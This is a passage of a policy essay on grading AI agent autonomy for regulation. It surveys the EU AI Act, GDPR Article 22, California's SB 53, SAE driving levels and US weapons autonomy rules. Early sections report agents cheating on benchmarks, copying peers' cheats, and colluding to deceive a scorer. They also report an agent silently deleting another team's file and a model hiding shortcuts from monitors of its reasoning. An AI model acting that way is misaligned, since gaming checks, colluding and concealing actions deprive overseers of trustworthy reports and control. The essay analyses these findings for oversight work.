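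The effect persisted when agents moved to a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen no submissions. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Vaid found that the same agent can cheat at very different rates depending on what its teammates have written down. Cheating is not the same as autonomy, but the result counts against any scheme that tests an agent alone and applies the score to a team.

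Agents designed to work separately can still coordinate. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive a benchmark's automatic scorer. An inspector working from the design documents would have graded them as 1,200 separate agents. Detecting this coordination requires a log of what passes between agents as well as what each one does.

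### How the description changes the judgement

Reviewers' judgements of an agent may depend on how someone describes it. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked members of the public to read a short story in which a user and an AI system contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. Different groups read versions in which the AI chose more or less for itself. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much the user and the AI had each caused the outcome.

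| What the AI chose | AI as cause | User as cause |
|---|---|---|
| Neither goal nor means | 62.2 | 82.0 |
| The means only | 79.5 | 50.9 |
| The goal and the means | 78.1 | 48.0 |

The ratings changed a lot when the AI chose the means, but barely changed further when it also chose the goal. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reserve the top level of goal complexity for systems that generate their own goals. People judging by intuition might not distinguish these systems from ones that choose only the means.

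In another version, the AI still chose only the means, but the story described it as two parts: a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. The user did the same thing as in the original story, yet the user's rating as a cause fell from 50.9 to 25.0. The tool scored 78.4 and the language model 68.7. Nobody had told participants to divide a fixed amount of responsibility, but describing the AI as two parts seems to have led them to assign less of it to the user.

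Ratings also depended on whether the human or the AI gave the order. A human who ordered the hacking outright scored 82 as a cause, while an AI that gave a human the same order scored about 56. This gap may be reasonable, because a person can refuse an order more easily than most people think an AI can. But it means intuitive ratings reflect both what a system did and what kind of thing people believe it is.

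Online participants in Britain and the United States judged one fictional crime. Carro and Lagnado recruited the groups for the one-part and two-part stories separately, so some of the fall from 50.9 to 25.0 could come from differences between the groups. Trained inspectors might also be harder to sway. The risk is still worth taking seriously, because inspectors often work from descriptions written by the developer, who can choose whether to present the system as "an agent" or "a planning model with a set of tools".

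A standard form would help. It could require reviewers, before they give any score, to record who set the goal, who chose the steps, who could have stopped the action and who carried it out.

### Autonomy is not conduct

Even if an inspector avoided all of these errors and scored every agent's autonomy correctly, the scores would not show how often the agents cheat, which a supervisor badly wants to know. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures this during ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. Faisal describes a case in which an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

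Every model faced the same 25 scenarios, so they presumably had much the same tools and freedom. Their conduct varied enormously:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The small differences are not reliable, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8% and its true rate could be close to the leader's. Chance is a poor explanation for the large differences, however. A company that replaced Gemini 3.8 Flash with GPT-6.2 Astra, while keeping the same scaffold and permissions, might see far less cheating at the same level of permitted autonomy.

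Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the scenarios resemble their own work. The company sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public tests itself. A low cheating rate doesn't make a model safe in other respects. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the most resistant to malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

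An agent's conduct also varies with the deployer's instructions. When Kouremetis added instructions against cheating, with a list of forbidden behaviours and a warning of automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more. Refining the autonomy scale won't capture conduct, so a regulator who wants to know about it has to measure it for the particular model and instructions, and report it next to the autonomy level.

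### Designing to the measure

When legal duties depend on a proxy, companies have a reason to change the proxy. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Volkswagen, for example, sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

An agent's developer could avoid strict duties without plain dishonesty. If those duties began at 30 minutes of unattended running, the developer could have the agent ask "Shall I continue?" after 29. Turn length is already a weak proxy for agency, and this would make it weaker. If duties depended on approvals, the developer could have users approve actions a hundred at a time. Where the law lets manufacturers choose their own level, a company could choose a low one.

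There is no record yet of developers doing this to avoid autonomy rules, since hardly any rules use such scores. The nearest evidence comes from the models' behaviour. In the Google run, pressure on the written reasoning led the model to mention shortcuts less but take more of them. In Kouremetis' experiment, the cheating that remained under the stricter instructions shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's infrastructure. Companies differ from models under training, but both can respond to a target by changing whatever is easiest to change.

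Private tests, surprise inspections and the use of several proxies at once would make gaming harder but can't end it, because any measure precise enough to trigger a duty gives a company something to aim at. A proposed proxy is better judged by whether the easiest way to lower the score also lowers the risk. A limit on running time fails this test because a timer satisfies it without lowering the risk. A requirement that reviewers catch most planted errors does better, because the easiest ways to meet it are to send reviewers fewer requests and give them time to read each one.

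## How laws define autonomy

Laws on AI and data protection use autonomy as a gate that determines whether a law applies to a system, a factor that a company or regulator weighs with others, or a cut-off at which rights or duties change. Outside the specialised rules for vehicles and weapons, lawmakers have rarely set an autonomy score for companies to aim at.

Alcohol can play all of these roles. A licensing rule might cover any drink that contains it, and a judge might consider drunkenness when sentencing. Drivers commit an offence if their blood alcohol exceeds a fixed level, and only this rule requires a breathalyser.

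### Any autonomy opens the gate

Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions. A system can meet this definition whether or not it adapts after deployment. The Act's rules on AI systems don't apply to software outside this definition.

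The Act doesn't provide a scale for the "varying levels" of autonomy it mentions. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says only that AI systems have "some degree of independence" from human involvement and some ability to operate without human intervention. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), first published in February and formally adopted in July, interpret this requirement as excluding only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A system that needs someone to type in every input still qualifies if it produces an output that nobody controlled or exactly specified. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over how the Act is interpreted.

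A coding assistant that suggests one line therefore meets the Act's autonomy requirement, as does an agent that writes and releases software overnight. Systems at all five of Feng and colleagues' levels of autonomy, from the user as operator to the user as observer, meet it, so an inspector does not need to know a product's level to decide whether the Act applies.

The requirement to infer accounts for most of the exclusions. The guidelines leave out systems that only execute rules written by people. They would exclude a three-line script that pays refunds all night without supervision, but include a language model doing the same job, even if a clerk approved every payment. A system can qualify without learning, because the guidelines also count some older expert systems, which reason from knowledge that specialists have encoded.

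The Act's drafters wanted their definition to match the work of international organisations (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*, opening of recital 12). Their main model was the definition from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies. In 2019 the OECD described AI systems as designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy. Its 2023 revision moved autonomy to a separate final sentence, which states that AI systems vary in how autonomous and adaptive they are. That sentence describes AI systems as a group, so it is hard to use as a test of whether a single system meets the definition.

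California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, uses similar words but applies them to each system. It defines an AI model as an engineered or machine-based system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and infers how to generate outputs. Courts are unlikely to exclude a system whose autonomy never changes, although the literal wording would, and the European Commission doesn't read the EU's wording that way either. In US federal law, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 defines AI by its ability to make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set, and doesn't mention autonomy.

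The undefined levels of autonomy that *Mind The Gap* criticises do little harm where a law uses autonomy only to decide which systems it covers, since nobody has to assign a level. They cause more trouble where a duty depends on the level.

### A factor without a method

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education and credit, as well as safety components of certain products. Under Article 14(3), oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", which is very close to what advocates of graded measurement want.

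One hiring agent ranks applicants for a recruiter, who reads every application before deciding whom to interview. Another sends out rejections by itself. For both, as for high-risk systems in general, Article 14(4) requires that the people in charge be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Article 14(3) implies that the agent sending rejections needs more oversight than that. Its provider (the Act's term for the developer) might have a recruiter review a sample of rejections before they go out. But the article gives no way to decide whether that sample should be 5% or 50%, and no weights for combining autonomy with risk and context.

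Article 14 is much more definite about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Generally, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. This duty doesn't depend on the system's level of autonomy.

No official EU text seems to explain how a provider should determine a system's level of autonomy. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official text of the Act's definitions, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but the Act has no corresponding definition of autonomy. The Commission's guidelines discuss autonomy in eight paragraphs, which describe two extremes, fully manual operation and operation with no human involvement, but define no levels between them. The guidelines call the level "an important consideration" for a provider designing oversight.

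The Commission could have borrowed the scale in ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI terminology, which runs from no automation, through assistance and several degrees of automation, to autonomy. Its guidelines cite this standard on the meaning of "inference" but not on autonomy. The standard and the AI Act would need some reconciling, because the standard reserves "autonomy" for systems that can change their own goals or area of use without outside control. By that test, an agent that runs a warehouse alone is fully automated but not autonomous, whereas even an email spam filter has enough autonomy to meet the Act's autonomy requirement.

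Recital 12 is also hard to apply because it combines independence from people with the ability to operate without them. ExxonMobil's data-repair system could do more alone than the company permits, so its level of autonomy is higher if the provider counts what it can do rather than what it is allowed to do. The phrase "designed to operate" seems to refer to what the developer intended. But a deployer may later switch off an approval step, which raises the system's autonomy after the provider has chosen the oversight measures.

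Leaving autonomy unmeasured in law has some advantages. Courts have long applied standards such as "reasonable care" without quantifying them. If the law sets no cut-off, a company can't design its product to stay just below one. A provider can also consider factors that a five-level scale would omit, such as how many people a mistake would affect. An unmeasured factor may be enough for someone designing an oversight system in good faith. It works less well in a dispute, because a provider and an inspector could assign different levels of autonomy and neither could cite a text that settles the matter.

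Recent amendments may make those judgements more consistent for some agents. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Commission's AI Office now has exclusive power to supervise AI systems when the same company develops both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, so a single body would assess many of the leading agents. The EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council announcement, lists exceptions, including law enforcement and financial institutions. National authorities generally still supervise agents built on another company's model, and could judge similar products differently.

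Autonomy also helps determine which rules apply. Article 7 allows the Commission to add uses to the Act's high-risk list. Before adding one, it must consider how far the system acts autonomously and whether a person can override it. It must also consider how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome, which Safin and Balta's scheme likewise treats as a separate factor.

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists what the Commission considers when it decides whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, a finding that brings extra duties for the developer. The list includes the model's size, training data and number of users, as well as evaluations that may cover its "level of autonomy" and the tools it can use. Because a model has no autonomy level of its own, the phrase makes most sense as a reference to how much the model can do alone when a scaffold lets it. Time horizons would be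 relevant evidence of that capability.

### When the oversight rules apply

The definition of an AI system has applied since 2 February 2025. Article 14 was due to take effect in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments now in force, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring agents, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

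Orrick adds that stand-alone systems already on the market in December 2027 will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them later. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if nobody modifies them. A hiring agent sold to private firms in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 14 as long as its developer made no substantial changes. This exemption may be short because developers often replace the model inside an agent, but whether a new model counts as a substantial modification will depend on the case.

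The amendments also exempt products covered by the EU's machinery rules from direct application of the AI Act. For many industrial robots, any duty to match oversight to autonomy will therefore have to come from the machinery rules, which allow the Commission to add equivalent safety requirements for AI.

### The cut-off at "solely"

The best-known legal cut-off, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), predates today's agents. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still make such a decision if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Safeguards generally still apply, and in the contract and consent cases they include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

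Article 22's cut-off is at the end of the scale where human involvement reaches zero. Checking whether a person took part isn't enough to apply it, because a bank could then escape Article 22 by paying someone to click "approve" on every refusal. European data protection authorities address this in their guidelines on automated decisions, which require human oversight to be meaningful and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. Someone who routinely applies the system's output without any real influence on the result doesn't count.

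In *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice considered a decision divided between two companies. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, automatically calculated how likely people were to repay their debts and sold the resulting scores to lenders. A lender refused an applicant a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked the agency what data it held and how it had worked out the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and treated the details as a trade secret. It argued that only the lender made decisions.

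The Court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case.

The Court was partly concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could decline to explain its score because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Both companies might comply with the law without the applicant ever learning how the score was calculated. Treating the score as the decision makes SCHUFA, which has that information, responsible for providing it.

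The ruling also makes it unnecessary to find out whether the bank's staff thought carefully about each application, which is hard to do and can't be inferred from approval rates. But the legal test is either met or not, while "draws strongly" is a matter of degree, and the Court didn't set a threshold. A bank that refuses 98% of low-scoring applicants probably meets the test, while one that refuses 60% after interviewing them may not.

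*SCHUFA* suggests that splitting a decision between an AI agent and a person won't necessarily avoid Article 22. If an insurer buys an agent that reads claims and marks some as fraudulent, and its staff reject nearly everything the agent marks, then by analogy the marking could be the decision. The insurer couldn't then avoid Article 22 by showing that a human signed each letter.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only a small part of what agents do. It protects individuals against significant decisions based on their personal data. An agent that deletes a company's database or moves chemicals around a plant can be completely unsupervised without making such a decision.

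Article 22 of the GDPR applies regardless of technique, so it can cover systems that the AI Act's definition of AI might exclude. The Commission's guidelines place some systems based on long-established methods, such as linear or logistic regression, outside that definition. Lenders have long used logistic regression to calculate credit scores. A broad reading of the guidelines would exclude these scores from the AI Act, although this is hard to reconcile with the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes assessing creditworthiness.

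Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts some systems in high-risk areas if they don't materially influence the outcome of decisions, such as those that only prepare material for an assessment or perform a narrow procedural task. The exemption never covers systems that profile people. Applying "materially influence", like applying "draws strongly", requires judging how much the human decision depends on the machine.

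The EU may yet change Article 22. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to it in a separate Digital Omnibus that would amend the GDPR. The campaign group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise among member states appeared to drop those changes. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the member states agreed a common position in October 2026, while the European Parliament had yet to settle its own. The existing wording remains in force.

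Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has already changed the UK version of the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. It defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act allows more of these decisions than the EU's GDPR does, with safeguards, but keeps tighter limits on those that rely on sensitive data such as health records. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement, so they could add the detail that the EU's wording leaves to courts and regulators.

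### Computing power and revenue instead

Recent laws on frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models, mostly do not use measures of agency to determine which companies they cover. SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same kinds of threshold.

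The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer can try to rebut this, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold under Annex XIII.

Training compute is much easier to estimate than autonomy. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models give a standard approximation:

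*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

*C* is the number of operations, *P* is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's. Two inspectors with the same training records should get almost the same answer, and a developer can do the calculation before training begins. The official texts provide no comparable way to determine a system's level of autonomy.

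Training compute is a proxy for a model's capability, but it indicates little about how people use the model. A chatbot with no tools and an agent that controls a bank account may run on the same model. A start-up that builds the banking agent on someone else's model hasn't trained a frontier model, so SB 53 doesn't treat it as a frontier developer. Better training methods can also produce an equally capable model with less compute, which would lower the compute figure but not the risk. Revenue is a reasonable guide to which companies can afford heavy duties, but an inspector can learn even less about an agent from it.

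These triggers suit the laws' main purpose, which is to make a few large developers prepare for catastrophes, but they can't show which of a developer's products or customers need the closest supervision.

SB 53 does include autonomy in its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers an incident in which a frontier model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one of several ways. Two of these involve autonomy. In one, the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" to carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a human did it. In the other, the model evades the control of its developer or user.

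SB 53's wording about oversight sets a cut-off that raises the same difficulty as "solely" in the GDPR. Suppose a criminal chooses a target and approves four steps of an attack, while an agent carries out hundreds of others. Whether the attack fits this part of the definition could depend on whether those approvals count as "meaningful" oversight, and SB 53 doesn't explain how to decide that.

### Rules written for agents

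The law firm Stevens & Bolton notes that neither the EU's AI Act, as recently amended, nor Britain's 2025 data law expressly addresses agentic AI. Both still apply to agents through their general terms. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer to addressing autonomy, though it doesn't require an autonomy score. It calls for developers of models with systemic risk to assess the danger of losing control of them, including through self-replication or resistance to being shut down.

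In the United States, NIST launched an AI agent initiative in February 2026, starting with security, agent identity and ways for agents to work together. Identity standards could help an inspector establish which agent took an action and on whose authority, but would not show how independently the agent acted.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, has asked more directly for evidence about agents. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page call for evidence that ran from 8 October to 20 November 2026. The call is not binding but will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will consider when enforcing the law.

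The UK ICO has made 30 requests for evidence under six themes, according to Rijo (2026) in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*. Eight concern transparency and five concern automated decisions, including how logs can support lawful decisions that pass through several stages. The ICO also asks how companies keep tamper-evident records of each agent's identity and actions. Grading autonomy is not one of the themes, but these records would help anyone doing it. In the insurance example, they could show what the agent marked, who saw it and how often a person changed the outcome.

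In March 2026, the ICO and the UK's competition, financial and communications regulators published a non-binding paper on the future of agentic AI, which describes five levels of autonomy. The four regulators agreed that existing rules on transparency, fairness and consumer protection apply to agents. When the call for evidence opened, the ICO's Richard Nevinson said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). In mid-November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

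| Text | Function of autonomy | Wording | Graded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 3(1) | Gate | "varying levels of autonomy" | No; some autonomy is enough |
| OECD definition (2023) | Description attached to a gate | AI systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | No levels given |
| SB 53, definition of an AI model | Gate | "varies in its level of autonomy" | No levels given |
| AI Act, Article 14(3) | Factor in human oversight | "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" | Yes, but with no levels or method |
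| AI Act, Article 7(2) | Factor in adding high-risk uses | How far the system "acts autonomously" | Yes, but with no levels or method |
| AI Act, Annex XIII | Factor in designating models | "level of autonomy" | Yes, but with no levels or method |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Cut-off | "based solely on automated processing" | No, though *SCHUFA* adds a question of degree |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Cut-off | "no meaningful human involvement" | No, though "meaningful" is a question of degree |
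| SB 53, definition of catastrophic risk | Cut-off | "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | No, though "meaningful" is a question of degree |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, coverage of developers | None | Thresholds for computing power and revenue | Numerical, but not a measure of agency |

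## What vehicle and weapons rules show about graded autonomy

Carmakers and armed forces have classified machines by autonomy for more than a decade, and duties in both fields depend on the category. Their experience is the best evidence so far on whether rules can be based on degrees of autonomy. Regulators have relied on one or two dividing lines and made little use of finer grades.

### Who is driving?

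The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels in its standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The levels run from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full driving automation). They depend on who does the moment-to-moment driving, who takes over when something goes wrong (the fallback), and the conditions in which the system can work, such as motorways in dry weather. SAE calls these conditions the operational design domain.

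| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | None |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | User, when asked | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a person could drive |

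The largest change for the person in the car comes between levels 2 and 3. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* describes a level 2 traffic jam assistant that steers and keeps its distance on a freeway while the driver monitors the road. With a level 3 system in the same traffic, the driver can look away until the car signals them to take over.

Driving and fallback are separate abilities. Under SAE International's *J3016* (2016), a level 3 system can do all the driving within its domain but may be unable to handle every failure, so it sometimes has to hand control back to the human driver.

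A vehicle's automation level depends on what the driver still has to do, not on how skilled the car is. A shuttle that drives slowly around one car park is at level 4 if it can always bring itself to a safe stop. A system that steers through city traffic for an hour is only at level 2 if the driver has to watch throughout. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* points out that the levels apply to features rather than whole vehicles, so one car can have a level 2 feature for city streets and a level 3 feature for traffic jams.

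The manufacturer sets a driving feature's level, along with its domain and proper use. The level reflects what the manufacturer designed the feature to do, not a measurement of its performance. A prototype designed for level 4 stays at level 4 even while a test driver supervises it, which makes sense to engineers because the supervision is temporary. But a regulator can learn only the manufacturer's intent from a car's level, not how often the car crashes. SAE's summary, *Automated Driving*, describes the levels as technical rather than legal, though regulators have attached duties to them.

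### Two sets of crash reports

Since 2021 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, has required companies to report certain crashes involving level 2 systems or automated driving systems, SAE's term for levels 3 to 5. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, the requirement applies if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before a crash that, for example, killed or hospitalized someone. This window keeps a crash in the statistics even if the system handed back control just before impact.

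An amendment that took effect in June 2025 eased several of these duties, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. If a car needs towing after a crash but nobody is hurt and no airbag inflates, the company must still report the crash if an automated driving system was on, but no longer if a level 2 system was. Hawkins's *Trump updates Biden's robo-car crash reporting rule to benefit Tesla* notes that this helps Tesla most because it has so many level 2 cars on the road. In 2026, NHTSA asked for approval to collect the reports for three more years in a notice titled *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*.

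Companies have struggled to apply even this one dividing line. NHTSA found that some had reported level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and vice versa. These companies were classifying their own products under SAE International's *J3016*, whose 2018 edition has 35 pages of definitions. Outside reviewers grading AI agents with a one-page scale will probably make more mistakes.

### Rules that test the car

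UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers only driving in a lane while the person at the wheel does something else. A car's approval depends on how the system performs in tests, not on its level of automation, although people often call the regulation the first binding international rule for level 3 cars. At first the regulation allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h.

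The system must check that the driver is available, for instance by tracking their eyes or head. When it needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand". If the driver doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a stop at minimum risk, but except in a severe failure it must wait at least ten seconds before starting to do so. At 130 km/h a car covers about 360 metres in that time, so the system must be able to keep driving safely for that distance after detecting that it needs the driver. A recorder stores each activation and transition demand, so investigators can establish whether the driver or the system was supposed to be driving.

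Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does not use levels. A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if its maker intends it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally in specified places and circumstances. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to step in immediately. Ministers must set safety principles that aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act considers the maker's intention, as SAE does, but also what the vehicle can actually do.

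The Act then separates journeys that need a person ready to take over, called the "user-in-charge", from those that don't. The user-in-charge sits within reach of the controls but doesn't drive, and commits no offence if the car runs a red light while the system is on. The company that obtained the authorisation answers to the regulator instead. The user-in-charge must still respond to a transition demand and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. Without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator takes on the duties. The government planned to bring the full scheme into operation in the second half of 2027, so courts have yet to interpret these terms.

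### Tesla's level 2

Tesla told California's regulators that its Full Self-Driving software was level 2, although the product's name suggested that the car needed no driver. The classification was correct under SAE's definitions, because the driver had to watch the road at all times. It also kept customers' cars outside the state's permit and reporting rules for autonomous test vehicles, which start at level 3.

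In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million US cars for a software update because the controls on Autopilot, its simpler system, might not prevent drivers from misusing it. NHTSA closed its investigation the following April, having identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. The agency described a gap between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

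In 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". An administrative judge agreed and proposed suspending the company's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The department adopted the finding in December 2025 but gave Tesla time to change its marketing. By then Tesla was calling the more advanced product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In February 2026 the department announced that Tesla had also stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing in California and would avoid the suspension.

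The Californian case concerned the names and did not challenge the level 2 classification. A correct classification can still be a poor guide to how people behave, because level 2 assumes that the driver is supervising but does not ensure it. Britain's Act makes it an offence to promote an unauthorised vehicle in a way that is likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself.

Tesla also runs robotaxis, which began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 on a version of the same software. The company reports their crashes in the automated driving category. Closely related software can therefore be classed as automated driving or not, depending on whether the company expects a driver to supervise.

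### Who selects the target?

US policy grades a weapon's autonomy by who chooses the target. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further operator input. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it is intended to attack only targets that an operator has chosen. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning a person can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes these three categories as having humans out of, in and on the loop, respectively, and notes that they depend mainly on the operator's role rather than the weapon's technical sophistication.

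Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 revision of the directive dropped the word "human" before "operator". This changes little, since the directive defines an operator as a person. The directive is stricter here than Feng and colleagues' five levels, which let another AI system be the user who approves an agent's action.

The directive also specifies what counts as selecting a target. An operator can select a particular formation of tanks, but "tanks" or one model of tank is too general. A homing missile is semi-autonomous if its crew fires it at a formation they have located and times the launch so that nothing else should be in view when the missile's seeker switches on. The same missile is autonomous if the crew sends it to search an area for any tank of a given model.

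The procedures for using a weapon can therefore determine its category. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, observes that some weapons able to act fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of the doctrine for using them. As with Tesla's software, the category describes how people are supposed to use the machine, and a commander under pressure may use it differently. To prevent this, the directive requires specific approval before anyone uses or modifies a weapon in a way that would take it outside its exemption.

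### The Pentagon's senior review

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. Before fielding, the officials must verify, among other things, that realistic testing has assessed the weapon's reliability and that operators can easily switch its functions on and off. The design must also keep each attack within the time and area the commander intended. If the weapon can't do this, it must break off or ask an operator before continuing. A substantial change to the algorithms, mission, setting or targets requires a new review.

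The exemptions depend on more than autonomy. A supervised gun that shoots down missiles attacking a crewed ship needs no senior review, because it defends a particular place, its targets are objects, and a person can stop it. The same gun would lose the exemption if it were used against people. This is close to setting thresholds on several dimensions of an agentic profile instead of adding the dimensions into one score.

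There is little public evidence of how well the review works. In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that qualified, or perhaps the deputy secretary of defense had waived the review, as the directive allows in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since required annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notification of any waiver.

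Officials also disagree about what the directive requires. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that it does not require a human in the loop. Yet a Defense Department official, quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, cited the directive as maintaining that a human operator has always been in the loop. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can meet this requirement by deciding where, when and why to launch a weapon, without approving each target. The US government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term that can mean different things even for different functions of one weapon.

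These rules may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, or by early September, and annual reviews after that. No updated text appears to be public, so the 2023 definitions are the latest available. A Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would write the review into law and require weapons to keep records of how they select targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, whatever its level of autonomy or supervision.

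CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls for a wider definition that would include the software that picks targets and directs many drones at once. Reviewers who examine each drone separately could miss the part of the system that makes the lethal decision, much as people who grade agents one at a time can miss how independently the agents act as a group. But the proposal would cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which, read literally, might include software that only sorts sensor data. The current directive excludes cyberspace capabilities, so an AI agent that chose and attacked enemy computer networks by itself would need no senior review under it.

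### A similar definition with different duties

The International Committee of the Red Cross defines autonomous weapons in much the same way, as weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. Its 2021 position adds that, after someone activates such a weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile", such as the shape and heat of a military vehicle. The person who activated it doesn't know exactly what, when or where it will strike.

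Both definitions are based on what the weapon does, so a weapon can meet either one without containing any AI. The Red Cross has described mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons because a mine explodes when something sets off its sensor, but the Pentagon's directive excludes them.

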